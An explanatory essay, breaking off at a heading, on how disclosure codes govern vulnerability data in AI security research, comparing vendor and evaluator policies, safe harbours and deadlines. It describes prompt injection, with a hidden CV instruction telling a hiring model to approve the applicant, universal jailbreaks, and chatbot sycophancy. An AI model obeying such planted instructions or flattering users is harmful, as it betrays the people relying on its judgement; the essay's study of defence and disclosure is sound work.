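# Can ethics and disclosure codes constrain the use of vulnerability data in AI security research?

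## What vulnerability data is and what could make a promise about it hold

Vulnerability data is information that helps someone exploit a flaw in a computer system. It includes technical descriptions of flaws, working attack code, prompts that bypass an AI model's safeguards, unpublished methods of breaking ciphers, and transcripts of red-team exercises (tests in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf). People gather such data when they study the security of AI systems or use AI models to find bugs in ordinary software.

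Many researchers, or their employers, publish codes. A code is a public statement by a person, company or profession of how it will behave, in this case how it will store, share, use and disclose what it finds. It is not legally binding unless something else, such as a contract or statute, makes it so. Whether it constrains anyone in practice depends mostly on who could see a breach and what would happen to the person who committed one, rather than on the code's text.

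### One flaw from discovery to publication

Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which most cloud services run. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use it to become the machine's administrator. Its timeline is public, which makes it a good case to follow.

Xint, the team at the security firm Theori that found Copy Fail, calls the discovery AI-assisted. Taeyang Lee, a researcher there, noticed that one system call passes pages of the kernel's file cache to its cryptographic code, and suspected that few people had looked for bugs along that path. Xint's AI tool then audited the whole cryptographic subsystem in roughly an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious bug it found. At that point, only the finder had the data. A dishonest finder could have sold it or used it to break into machines, and nobody else would have known there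 was anything to look for.

Xint reported the Copy Fail flaw to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Developers committed a fix to the main source code on 1 April, and the public learned of the flaw on 29 April. In between, Xint withheld its working exploit so that the distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, could prepare patches. Stored exploits can be stolen or quietly reused, and the risk grows with the number stored.

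Some collections of vulnerability data are now very large. Anthropic (2026), the AI company, runs its Claude models over open-source software and keeps a public dashboard of the results. On 2 November 2026 the dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers, the companies or volunteers responsible for fixing the software, had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. About 4,460 reported flaws therefore had no known fix. Anthropic had not yet sent maintainers the other nearly 33,000 candidates, most of which no outside firm had reviewed. On 22 May the figures were 1,596 reported and 97 patched, according to the mailing-list archive Openwall (2026), so the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled in under six months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already explained in May that progress is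 now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

Reporting a flaw gives someone else a copy of the data, and the finder's promise does not cover what the recipient does with it. In the Copy Fail case, outsiders could not even find out what the recipients had received. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, asked on a public mailing list exactly what Xint had told the kernel team. Greg Kroah-Hartman of that team, replying as Greg KH (2026) in the same thread, could not remember whether the report had included an exploit or a description of the flaw's severity; that was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago". He added that the team's role ends once a fix lands and that it makes no announcements. The fix also partly disclosed the flaw, because Linux development is public. From 1 April, anyone who read the change closely could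 try to work back to the flaw, four weeks before most users heard of it.

Xint released its exploit, a 732-byte Python script, with the announcement. According to its page, the major distributions had already released patched builds, but HotHardware's *Critical Copy Fail Linux Flaw Lets Hackers Gain Root Access* described the patches as still in development and reported no attacks so far. Two days later, according to the timeline in Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

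### Flaws that AI finds and flaws in AI

AI helped to find Copy Fail, a flaw in ordinary software, which developers can usually repair. Flaws in AI models are often different. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant adds a hidden instruction to approve the application, and the model may follow it.

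The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a box on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text, and all it does is predict the next token, or fragment of a word. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of the text, or mark which parts are data, but the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks it quite likely that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. He recommends limiting the damage instead, for example by denying powerful tools to any model that is reading a stranger's email.

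Some of this also applies to jailbreaks, though less neatly. A developer can train a model to refuse a known jailbreak or add a filter to block it, but attackers can keep rephrasing the attack, and the fix may block only close variants. A developer that has released the model's weights cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

A promise to keep a kernel bug secret temporarily has a natural end, because the person who reports the bug can expect a patch. But someone who finds a prompt that nobody can fully block has to choose between keeping it secret indefinitely and publishing it while it still works.

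### Why the data is hard to govern

A proof of concept, the code or prompt that shows a flaw is real, is about the most useful thing a finder can send. The maintainer runs it, watches the system fail, writes a fix, and runs it again to check the fix. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a joint guide issued by CISA and four partner agencies in July 2026, lists a proof of concept among the contents of an ideal report. Attackers want the same file, and removing the dangerous part would usually remove the part the maintainer needs.

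Copying vulnerability data is also free, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

Misuse is also hard to trace, as a second Linux flaw shows better than Copy Fail does. Hyunwoo Kim reported the pair of bugs known as Dirty Frag to the kernel's maintainers at the end of April 2026. He also sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May he gave the details and the exploit to the distributions' private security list under embargo, meaning that everyone who knew agreed to stay silent for a time. The same day someone else published an exploit. Kim called this person an "unrelated third party", and The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that nobody knows who it was. The timing would fit a leak from the private list, but it would also fit a stranger who had worked backwards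 from the patches or found the flaw independently. Kim's word "unrelated" suggests it wasn't a leak, but he may have had no way to be sure.

It is normal not to know whether attackers learned of a flaw through a leak or found it themselves. CISA and its partners warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, even by accident, and that attackers may discover a flaw on their own while everyone else keeps quiet. A person who did leak can therefore always claim that the attackers found the flaw independently.

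### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

The norms that today's codes draw on came out of a dispute over full disclosure, the practice of publishing every detail of a flaw to everyone at once. Its main forum through the 1990s was Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Defenders of full disclosure argued that administrators needed the details to protect themselves and that vendors would not act without pressure.

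In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which a timeline at the University of Fribourg describes as the first attempt to formalise disclosure to the vendor. Version 2.0 gave the vendor five working days to reply, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. It let the finder decide what to eventually publish, including exploit tools.

Microsoft wanted much more restraint than that. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed the company's security response centre, blamed published exploits for a year of destructive worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He had good evidence for part of this, since the worms used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical code. He also conceded that vendors had released patches as much as a year earlier and that few people had installed them. Delaying publication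 until a patch was available would not have protected those users, which weakens the case for delay alone. Culp argued that finders should not publish exploit instructions even after a patch is released. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, replied that Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict the free flow of information about vulnerabilities.

A compromise called responsible disclosure emerged, in which researchers tell the vendor privately and publish once there has been time for a fix. Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted it to the internet's standards body as a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Such drafts lapse after six months. A year later, Schepherd (2003) still found no "formal, accepted, and enforced standard of practice".

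The term "responsible disclosure" implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. In 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Microsoft flaw five days after contacting the company, and attackers then used it against more than 10,000 machines, as eWeek's *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues* reported. Within weeks, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". Under the new definition, the finder tells the vendor or a go-between privately and gives the vendor the chance to offer a tested fix before details come out, with an exception when attacks are already under way. A Microsoft manager told Computerworld in *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the change "isn't a drastic departure at all". CISA and its partners still use the new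 name.

### Promises about disclosure and promises about use

All of that history is about who learns of a flaw and when. A disclosure promise commits the holder to tell certain people by a certain point, or to stay silent until then. A use promise covers what the holder must or must not do with the data in the meantime. It might rule out attacking anyone with the exploit, selling it, letting colleagues on other projects read it, or training a model on it.

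Published norms cover disclosure in far more detail than use. Microsoft's 2010 definition bars the finder from making an exploit public while the vendor works on a fix, but doesn't otherwise limit what the finder may do with it. CISA and its partners suggest prohibiting actions such as copying data or introducing malware. These prohibitions cover how a researcher tests a system, but not the file the researcher keeps afterwards.

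The two kinds of promise also differ in what outsiders can see. Publication is a public event with a date, but reading, copying or reusing a stored record normally happens inside one organisation, where an outsider would see nothing.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a promise that can constrain its maker from one that cannot:

1. Is the promise specific?
2. Can anyone see a breach?
3. Does a breach cost the promiser anything?
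4. Can the promiser change the terms alone?

RFPolicy sets a specific deadline of five working days, so it is clear when a vendor has missed it. Professional codes are mostly vaguer. CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations*, from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, collects several that bear on disclosure. The Association for Computing Machinery tells its members to honour confidentiality. USENIX, another computing association, asks system administrators in its code for them to disclose promptly any factors that might pose unexamined risks. Someone who knows of a dangerous flaw could cite the first code to justify keeping it secret, or the second to justify disclosing it.

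Unusually, Anthropic's dashboard publishes a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the text, for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them. This makes part of a disclosure promise checkable, but it doesn't show who used the finding before then, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

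Outsiders who have tried to audit the figures were not satisfied. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard's count of 421 patched flaws with the underlying ledger, which then showed 202. He also found 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that the company withholds details and asks for trust. The mismatched counts may just be bad bookkeeping, and Garrity suspects something like that. But an outsider who cannot reconcile the totals is unlikely to detect the misuse of a single record.

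Microsoft replaced its disclosure policy in 2010 by publishing a blog post, and nobody else had to agree. The change was mild, but Microsoft could have made a drastic one the same way. A promise that its maker can rewrite at will may not last once it becomes hard to keep.

### The deterrence condition

How much must a breach cost? The standard way to think about this comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Let G be the gain from breaking a promise rather than keeping it, S the size of the sanction in money, and p the chance of detection, taken here to mean detection that ends in the sanction. A person who breaks the promise ends up with G − S if caught and with G otherwise. On average that comes to

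p(G − S) + (1 − p)G = G − pS

This is a loss, and a calculating person keeps the promise, when

p × S > G

The chance p is a product of several chances. Nagin makes this point in *Deterrence* about arrest, conviction and sentence. For vulnerability data, someone has to notice the misuse, trace it to the right holder and then act on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher with an exploit could gain $100,000 by breaking a promise, and that the sanction (a lost job plus damages) would cost the researcher $500,000.

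| Invented case | Noticed | Traced | Acted on | p | p × S | Exceeds G? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sale | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $25,000 | No |
| Secret sale, every copy marked with its holder's name | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | $112,500 | Yes |
| Early publication under the researcher's own name | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $250,000 | Yes |

The same sanction that easily deters open publication doesn't deter the secret sale. If only the sanction changed, S would have to exceed $2 million to deter the sale, which is more than most researchers could ever pay. Better tracing would deter it without a larger sanction, and so would a smaller G. A quick patch reduces G because an exploit is worth little once everyone has fixed the flaw.

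In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling S, but evidence from criminology suggests that people respond more to p. Nagin's review finds that the certainty of being caught deters better than the severity of the punishment, and Tyler (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. The formula has no term for speed. Being caught must still lead to some sanction. Nagin cites an experiment in which people paid overdue fines when the alternative was a short but near-certain spell in jail. These studies deal with debtors, repeat offenders and gun crime, so applying them to security researchers is an extrapolation, though not an extreme one.

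The bare condition also leaves out conscience and habit. Becker allowed for them in a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. They matter most where p is close to zero, as it is for many promises about use, because a researcher who would never sell an exploit doesn't need to be deterred. Reputation among peers is easier to include, since it can count as part of S. Nagin thinks that informal penalties, such as lost standing and the censure of friends, may far exceed the formal one. That seems plausible in a small profession where people hire one another, but colleagues can shun someone only if they know who broke the promise.

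The condition also doesn't cover people who never make the calculation, such as an employee who mislays a laptop full of exploits. Inside a company, the person who gains from a breach may not be the one who bears the penalty. In that case, p × S can exceed G for the firm even though the employee with the file would still gain from a breach.

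## What the written commitments say, clause by clause

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to find flaws in other people's software, and both have published rules for what they do with the results. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to findings like those on its dashboard, and its current timelines take effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, first announced in June 2025, covers the flaws OpenAI finds. Transluce is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, covers flaws in those systems. Bugcrowd runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and its *Code of Conduct* binds those outsiders rather than Bugcrowd itself.

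| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Transluce | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Flaws it finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to test | Flaws it finds in open-source or commercial software | New flaws it finds while evaluating AI systems | Researchers' conduct on the platform |
| Who hears first | Vendor or maintainer | Vendor or maintainer, though OpenAI may tell others as well or instead | Generally the AI system's developer | The customer, through the proper channels |
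| Human review | "Generally", for every report | A security engineer reviews each report | No clause | Researchers must check any report they wrote with AI help |
| Exceptions | Open-ended ("various reasons") | Six grounds for going public, plus unspecified "exceptions in certain cases" | Five named exceptions | Each customer's brief overrides the disclosure rule |
| Who may amend | Anthropic may adjust deadlines; no clause on the rest | OpenAI may "change or deviate" | Transluce, which will announce material changes | No clause |
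| Retention | No clause | A manager keeps records, with no time limit | No clause | No clause on findings |
| Internal use | No clause | Restricted mailing list; OpenAI checks whether it runs the affected product | May hold back attack prompts for later tests | Report flaws, don't exploit them |
| Sale | No clause | No clause | No clause | No express clause, but any disclosure needs the customer's permission |
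| AI training | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause on training, but no AI tool that would reveal confidential information |
| Handing data to governments | No clause | May tell CISA and similar bodies, in the US and abroad, without the vendor's consent | No clause | No clause |

The top half of the table covers disclosure. The bottom half mostly covers use, on which the documents contain very few commitments. None of the four organisations sets a date for deleting an exploit or rules out training a model on its findings. A company could sell exploits or train on them without breaking any promise in these documents. This is not evidence that any company does either, and internal rules or contracts may forbid both.

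A clause restricting training isn't hard to write. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, states for example that firms may not train on any part of its evaluations.

OpenAI goes further than the others on internal handling. It manages disclosures on a restricted mailing list, and a member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected product. If it does, the team brings in whoever needs to act. This is sensible, and most companies would do the same, but it gives OpenAI a head start over the product's other users.

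### "Aim to", "generally" and "will"

Anthropic has written that "every report we send generally reflects" a finding that a human researcher confirmed. Because of the word "generally", one unchecked report wouldn't break this commitment, and it is hard to say how many would. OpenAI has written, without that qualifier, that a security engineer reviews each automated finding before the report goes out, so a single unchecked report would be a breach.

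Anthropic uses "aim" or "aims" five times and "generally" four times in its short policy. When a maintainer doesn't respond, for example, Anthropic "will aim to escalate" to an outside coordinator. AISLE, another organisation that looks for flaws, uses a plain "will" for the same situation in its *CNA Disclosure Policy*. It will try another channel, record each attempt with its date, and then go public. An outsider could ask AISLE for the dated record, but it is difficult to imagine what record would show that Anthropic had not aimed to escalate. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, also uses firm wording in the model policy it offers for other finders to copy, which includes the commitment "we adhere to" a maximum time limit.

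Anthropic firmly commits to labeling reports that began with an AI tool, and to contacting a project's maintainers to try to agree on a pace before sending them a large batch of findings. These are probably the strongest commitments in the document, because maintainers would notice a breach of either one at once. They protect maintainers from a flood of reports but don't restrict what Anthropic does with an exploit.

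The individual steps in OpenAI's policy are firmer than those in Anthropic's, but its last paragraph weakens all of them by reserving the right "to change or deviate from this policy". The right to deviate lets OpenAI depart from the policy without publishing a new text, which a change would normally require. OpenAI adds that the policy creates no contract, gives nobody any rights and that nobody may rely on it. The reliance clause matters because courts can sometimes enforce a promise that another person reasonably relied on, even without a contract.

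Bugcrowd's rules are much stricter, but they restrict researchers rather than Bugcrowd itself. Researchers may not disclose any submission without the customer's explicit permission, including duplicates and reports the customer has rejected as out of scope. Unless its own brief is more permissive, a customer can therefore decline to treat something as a flaw and still prevent the researcher from disclosing it.

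### The case for discretion

There are good reasons for some of this looseness. Suppose a company promises to publish every flaw after a fixed period, without exception, and its model then finds the same mistake in 400 open-source projects. If only 390 have a patch when the period ends, publishing would show attackers how to exploit the other ten. Under its clause for such patterns, Anthropic aims to give every affected maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public.

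OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defended the company's open-ended timelines on similar grounds. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could need closer work with maintainers and more time to fix properly. Canada's industry department (ISED) supports discretion over detail as well as timing. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators withhold sensitive details where sharing them could enable misuse or spoil the evaluation.

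A rigid duty of silence can also do harm, because users need to know about a flaw that attackers are already using, even when the vendor would prefer to wait. OpenAI's grounds for public disclosure include credible evidence of active exploitation.

These arguments are persuasive about when to publish and how much. But a company could still state flatly that it never sells an exploit, or that a person reads every report before it goes out, because neither practice requires flexibility in an emergency.

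A company can also keep its discretion but tell outsiders when it exercises it. SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its reports but commits to saying whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Anthropic comes close to this by promising to communicate any adjusted deadline and the reason for it, but it qualifies the promise with "as appropriate".

### A jailbreak and a flattering chatbot under Transluce's policy

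Transluce divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to use it to do concrete, near-term harm, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Behavioural flaws cover most other problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, manipulation and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong).

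Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak in a public chatbot. Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but this one may not meet its own definition, because the developer may be able to block only close variants of the prompt. Someone at Transluce would have to decide whether a partial fix counts as a fix.

If it does, Transluce would generally tell the developer first. It might also tell other developers whose models probably share the weakness. For publicly available systems, Transluce will generally disclose the weakness publicly within 60 days of notifying the developer, so if it notified the developer the same day, the public should hear by 30 April.

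Suppose that by mid-April the developer has built a filter that stops the original prompt but misses half of its rewordings. On 30 April Transluce could publish everything, or it could agree with the developer to wait because the developer has made a good-faith effort. It could also describe the jailbreak but withhold the prompt as an information hazard, meaning information that would foreseeably do more harm than good. It would probably do this if people had already downloaded the model's weights. Or it could release some of the attack prompts and keep the rest to test later fixes. If the developer had a history of retaliating against researchers, Transluce need not have warned it.

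All of these outcomes would comply with the policy. The 60-day limit still has some force, because a developer that has done nothing has no claim to an extension. But an outsider who knew only that 30 April had passed without an announcement could not tell whether Transluce had broken its commitment.

Sycophancy is a simpler case. Suppose the same chatbot praises every business plan users show it, including terrible ones. The 60-day limit doesn't apply to behavioural flaws, and Transluce has no general commitment to warn the developer. It decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer would be likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Transluce would probably publish straight away, because attackers gain little from knowing that a chatbot flatters people, while users could switch to a better one. It might warn the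 developer privately first if a single recent update had caused the problem, since the developer could undo the update within days and the short delay would do the public very little harm.

### AEF-1 and contracts that take priority

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, issued the standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. As Transluce describes it, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and implement a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. On that description, an evaluator could comply whether it waited ten days or two years to disclose. The requirement still gives outsiders a text to hold an evaluator to, but it does not ensure enforcement,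 as the forum recognizes. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum's open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, offers AEF-1 as one example of conditions that should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

Exact wording elsewhere in AEF-1 can also miss the conduct it should catch. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points to an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The answer on the checklist was still "No", which was literally true. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well, and PNAS goes back 48 months. This example is about conflicts of interest, but a promise about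 exploits could have the same kind of gap, because a company that swore never to sell them could still trade them for something else.

The most important exception in Transluce's policy may be the one for binding agreements. Evaluators sometimes sign a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access to a system, perhaps before its release. In that case Transluce commits only to a good-faith effort to follow the spirit of its policy within the contract's limits. If it had found the March jailbreak in an unreleased model, the 60-day limit would not have applied, because that limit covers publicly available systems, and the contract could have barred publication altogether. Transluce is right to admit this, since it can hardly promise to break its contracts. But evaluators may find the most serious flaws through privileged access, and the public usually can't read the contracts.

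AI companies and evaluators are still arguing over what such contracts should contain. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum called for narrower non-disclosure agreements that would let companies redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect a short list of interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

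### What AI vendors agree to receive

A promise to tell the vendor first only works if the vendor accepts reports. To see how many do, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the companies from lists that the market-research firm Gartner publishes for nine product categories. They looked for each company's policy on bug-bounty platforms, on the web and in security.txt files, which many websites use to give a security contact, and then checked the company's own site.

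The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran a paid bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers split the AI-related text of those policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and scored 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

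Companies that mentioned AI accepted reports about some problems more often than others. Nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, accepted reports about it. For prompt injection the figure was 10 of 14, and for jailbreaks 3 of 11. These numbers are small, but the order makes sense. Model extraction threatens the vendor's own property, while Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

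A finder with a working jailbreak may have promised to tell the vendor privately, only to learn that the vendor doesn't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Nobody has agreed to fix anything, so it isn't clear what the finder is waiting for.

Piao and colleagues caution that a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily refusing AI reports. The coding-tool company Cursor had no AI clause, yet it had patched a prompt-injection flaw. The study also couldn't measure private bounty programmes, and its data end in August 2025. OpenAI has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as prompt injection in AI agents, according to SecurityBrief, though researchers have to apply to take part. Vendors also face outside pressure from ETSI EN 304 223, a European AI security standard that is not itself law. Under it, developers should engage with outside reports and have contingency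 plans for models they can't easily update, according to *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, a guide from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne.

### Safe harbour as an exchange

Testing someone else's system can be illegal even when the tester means well. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that a company's terms of service may also forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can discourage researchers.

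A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules, many of which concern data. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes Anthropic's terms for outsiders who test its systems. Researchers may do only what they need to prove that a flaw exists, they may not copy out or delete data, and they may not tell anyone else about the flaw without notice from the company. Bugcrowd likewise tells researchers to access the minimum necessary, and to stop and report as soon as they come across user data.

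Under this exchange, a researcher who breaks the rules loses the protection, a sanction that most codes lack. This raises S in the deterrence condition, the penalty for being caught. It does little to raise p, the chance of being caught, because the company still has to find out what happened to the file. It also doesn't affect criminals, who act without permission.

In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. The following month Longpre and Appel presented a proposal with 34 authors. Under it, a developer would commit not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken its rules of engagement. Researchers would file standard flaw reports with a new coordination centre, which would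 pass them to every affected company, since one jailbreak often works on several firms' models. Researchers would not have to contact each company themselves, but collecting reports of many unfixed flaws in one place and sending them to more people would make leaks more likely.

Several of the same people later built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. FLARE-AI is meant to connect the existing systems rather than replace them. Its form first classifies the problem and then shows only the relevant questions. The reporter can send the result to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or download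 it without leaving a copy on the system or sending it to anyone. The download option is valuable for dangerous material because every recipient has its own terms on what it may share.

HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research requires, among other things, that the researcher use the information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the kind of system under test, or of the people who use it. This is a rare example of a promise about use. "Primarily" leaves room for a conference talk or a paid product, but clearly not for selling the exploit to criminals.

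HackerOne has also made the promise somewhat harder to withdraw. Once a company switches on the AI safe harbour, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, and under HackerOne's guidance a company may not remove protection retroactively. If the company and a researcher disagree about whether research was in good faith, they should consult common best practice rather than either deciding alone. But HackerOne names no arbiter, so a company with lawyers would still have the advantage.

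A few vendors also limit their own use of a researcher's report. GitHub may pass the substance of a report to an affected third party, but only after notifying the researcher and getting a commitment that the third party won't take legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. OpenAI asks finders to keep a flaw in its own products private while it works on a fix, and promises not to disclose the report outside "OpenAI and relevant partners". It is hard to judge how much protection that promise gives without knowing who the partners are.

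### Researchers without protection

Most vendors still offer no safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI and 18% of the 120 that don't. That is about 54 companies, or one in five of all the companies sampled.

Even where a safe harbour exists, researchers can easily go outside what it covers. HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Many AI products run on another firm's model, so a researcher who attacks a shop's AI assistant may also be attacking a model whose developer has made no such promise. The shop would support the researcher against a claim over authorised research, but it can't stop the developer from bringing one.

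In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who studies sycophancy, for instance, may not be looking for a security flaw. The policy also governs only federal prosecutors, so states can still prosecute researchers and companies can still sue them.

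If a model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves or sends them as evidence may commit a crime, whatever their motives, and a vendor's promise not to sue is no defence. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only one gave reporters guidance on such material.

AI models may also refuse to help researchers test other systems. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten bills, four of them now law, from seven US states. None makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. Disclose.io infers that this will give developers another reason to refuse requests that merely look like hacking. Connecticut's law is the best for researchers because it defines a cyberattack as access that is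 unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes tests approved by the system's owner. But the law doesn't stop a developer from treating an approved test as misuse and cutting off the researcher's access.

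## Disclosure deadlines and the risk of rediscovery

A disclosure deadline is a date on which the finder will publish a flaw whether or not anyone has fixed it. It is one of the easiest promises in a code for outsiders to check, provided they know when the countdown began.

In the usual process, the finder sends a report to the vendor or maintainer, which starts the countdown to the disclosure deadline, and the recipient acknowledges it. If nobody replies, the finder asks an outside coordinator to try to reach someone responsible. The maintainer then releases a patch. The finder publishes the technical details some weeks after the patch, so that users have time to install it, or at the deadline if no patch exists.

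A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor, since no company wants its customers to read about a flaw it hasn't fixed. The finder has promised to publish once the deadline passes, but is sometimes reluctant to do so because publishing an unfixed flaw can hurt users who did nothing wrong. A vendor that understands this may expect the finder to back down, so the deadline works best when the finder has a record of publishing on time.

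### Project Zero's 90-day rule

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set the standard deadline of 90 days. When Google (2015) extended that deadline to the rest of the company, it argued that attackers invest far more in finding flaws than defenders do, and that a flaw in a popular product "is often already known by advanced and stealthy actors". If that is right, a vendor that delays is mostly keeping the flaw secret from its own customers.

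Google Project Zero (2019) states its disclosure terms in each report and quotes them in its policy FAQ. If the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, the report becomes public 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it becomes public at the deadline. If a vendor patches on day 80, for example, its users have until day 110 to update before the report is public. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the limit to seven days, with a possible three-day grace period, if attackers are already using the flaw. If the vendor patches within the grace period, details come out on day 37.

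Vendors mostly complied. Security Magazine, reporting on the team's policy for 2020, gave the share of reports fixed within the deadline as 97.7%.

The current "90+30" form dates from 2021, and in July 2025 Project Zero added a trial of earlier notice. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of each report, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The main purpose was to alert companies that build on someone else's code, such as a phone maker that ships another firm's graphics driver, because they often take a long time to pass on a fix that already exists. Willis accepted that some vendors would get unwelcome attention, but thought that by 2025 nobody should be alarmed to hear that a product has a flaw.

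The trial also lets outsiders see which vendors are late. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 46 of the 2026 reports as having reached their deadline by 3 November. Vendors had fixed 37 of them in time, or about 80%. Six of the nine misses were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the other three came from outside firms. Two of the Pixel flaws still had no fix 231 days after Project Zero reported them. These figures don't establish that vendors have slowed down since 2020, because the sample is small and heavy on phones and image-processing code, and vendors fixed three of the nine overdue flaws only four to eleven days late. But Google does worst in a table it publishes itself, which suggests that the team isn't altering the record to favor its employer.

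### Anthropic's move to 30 days

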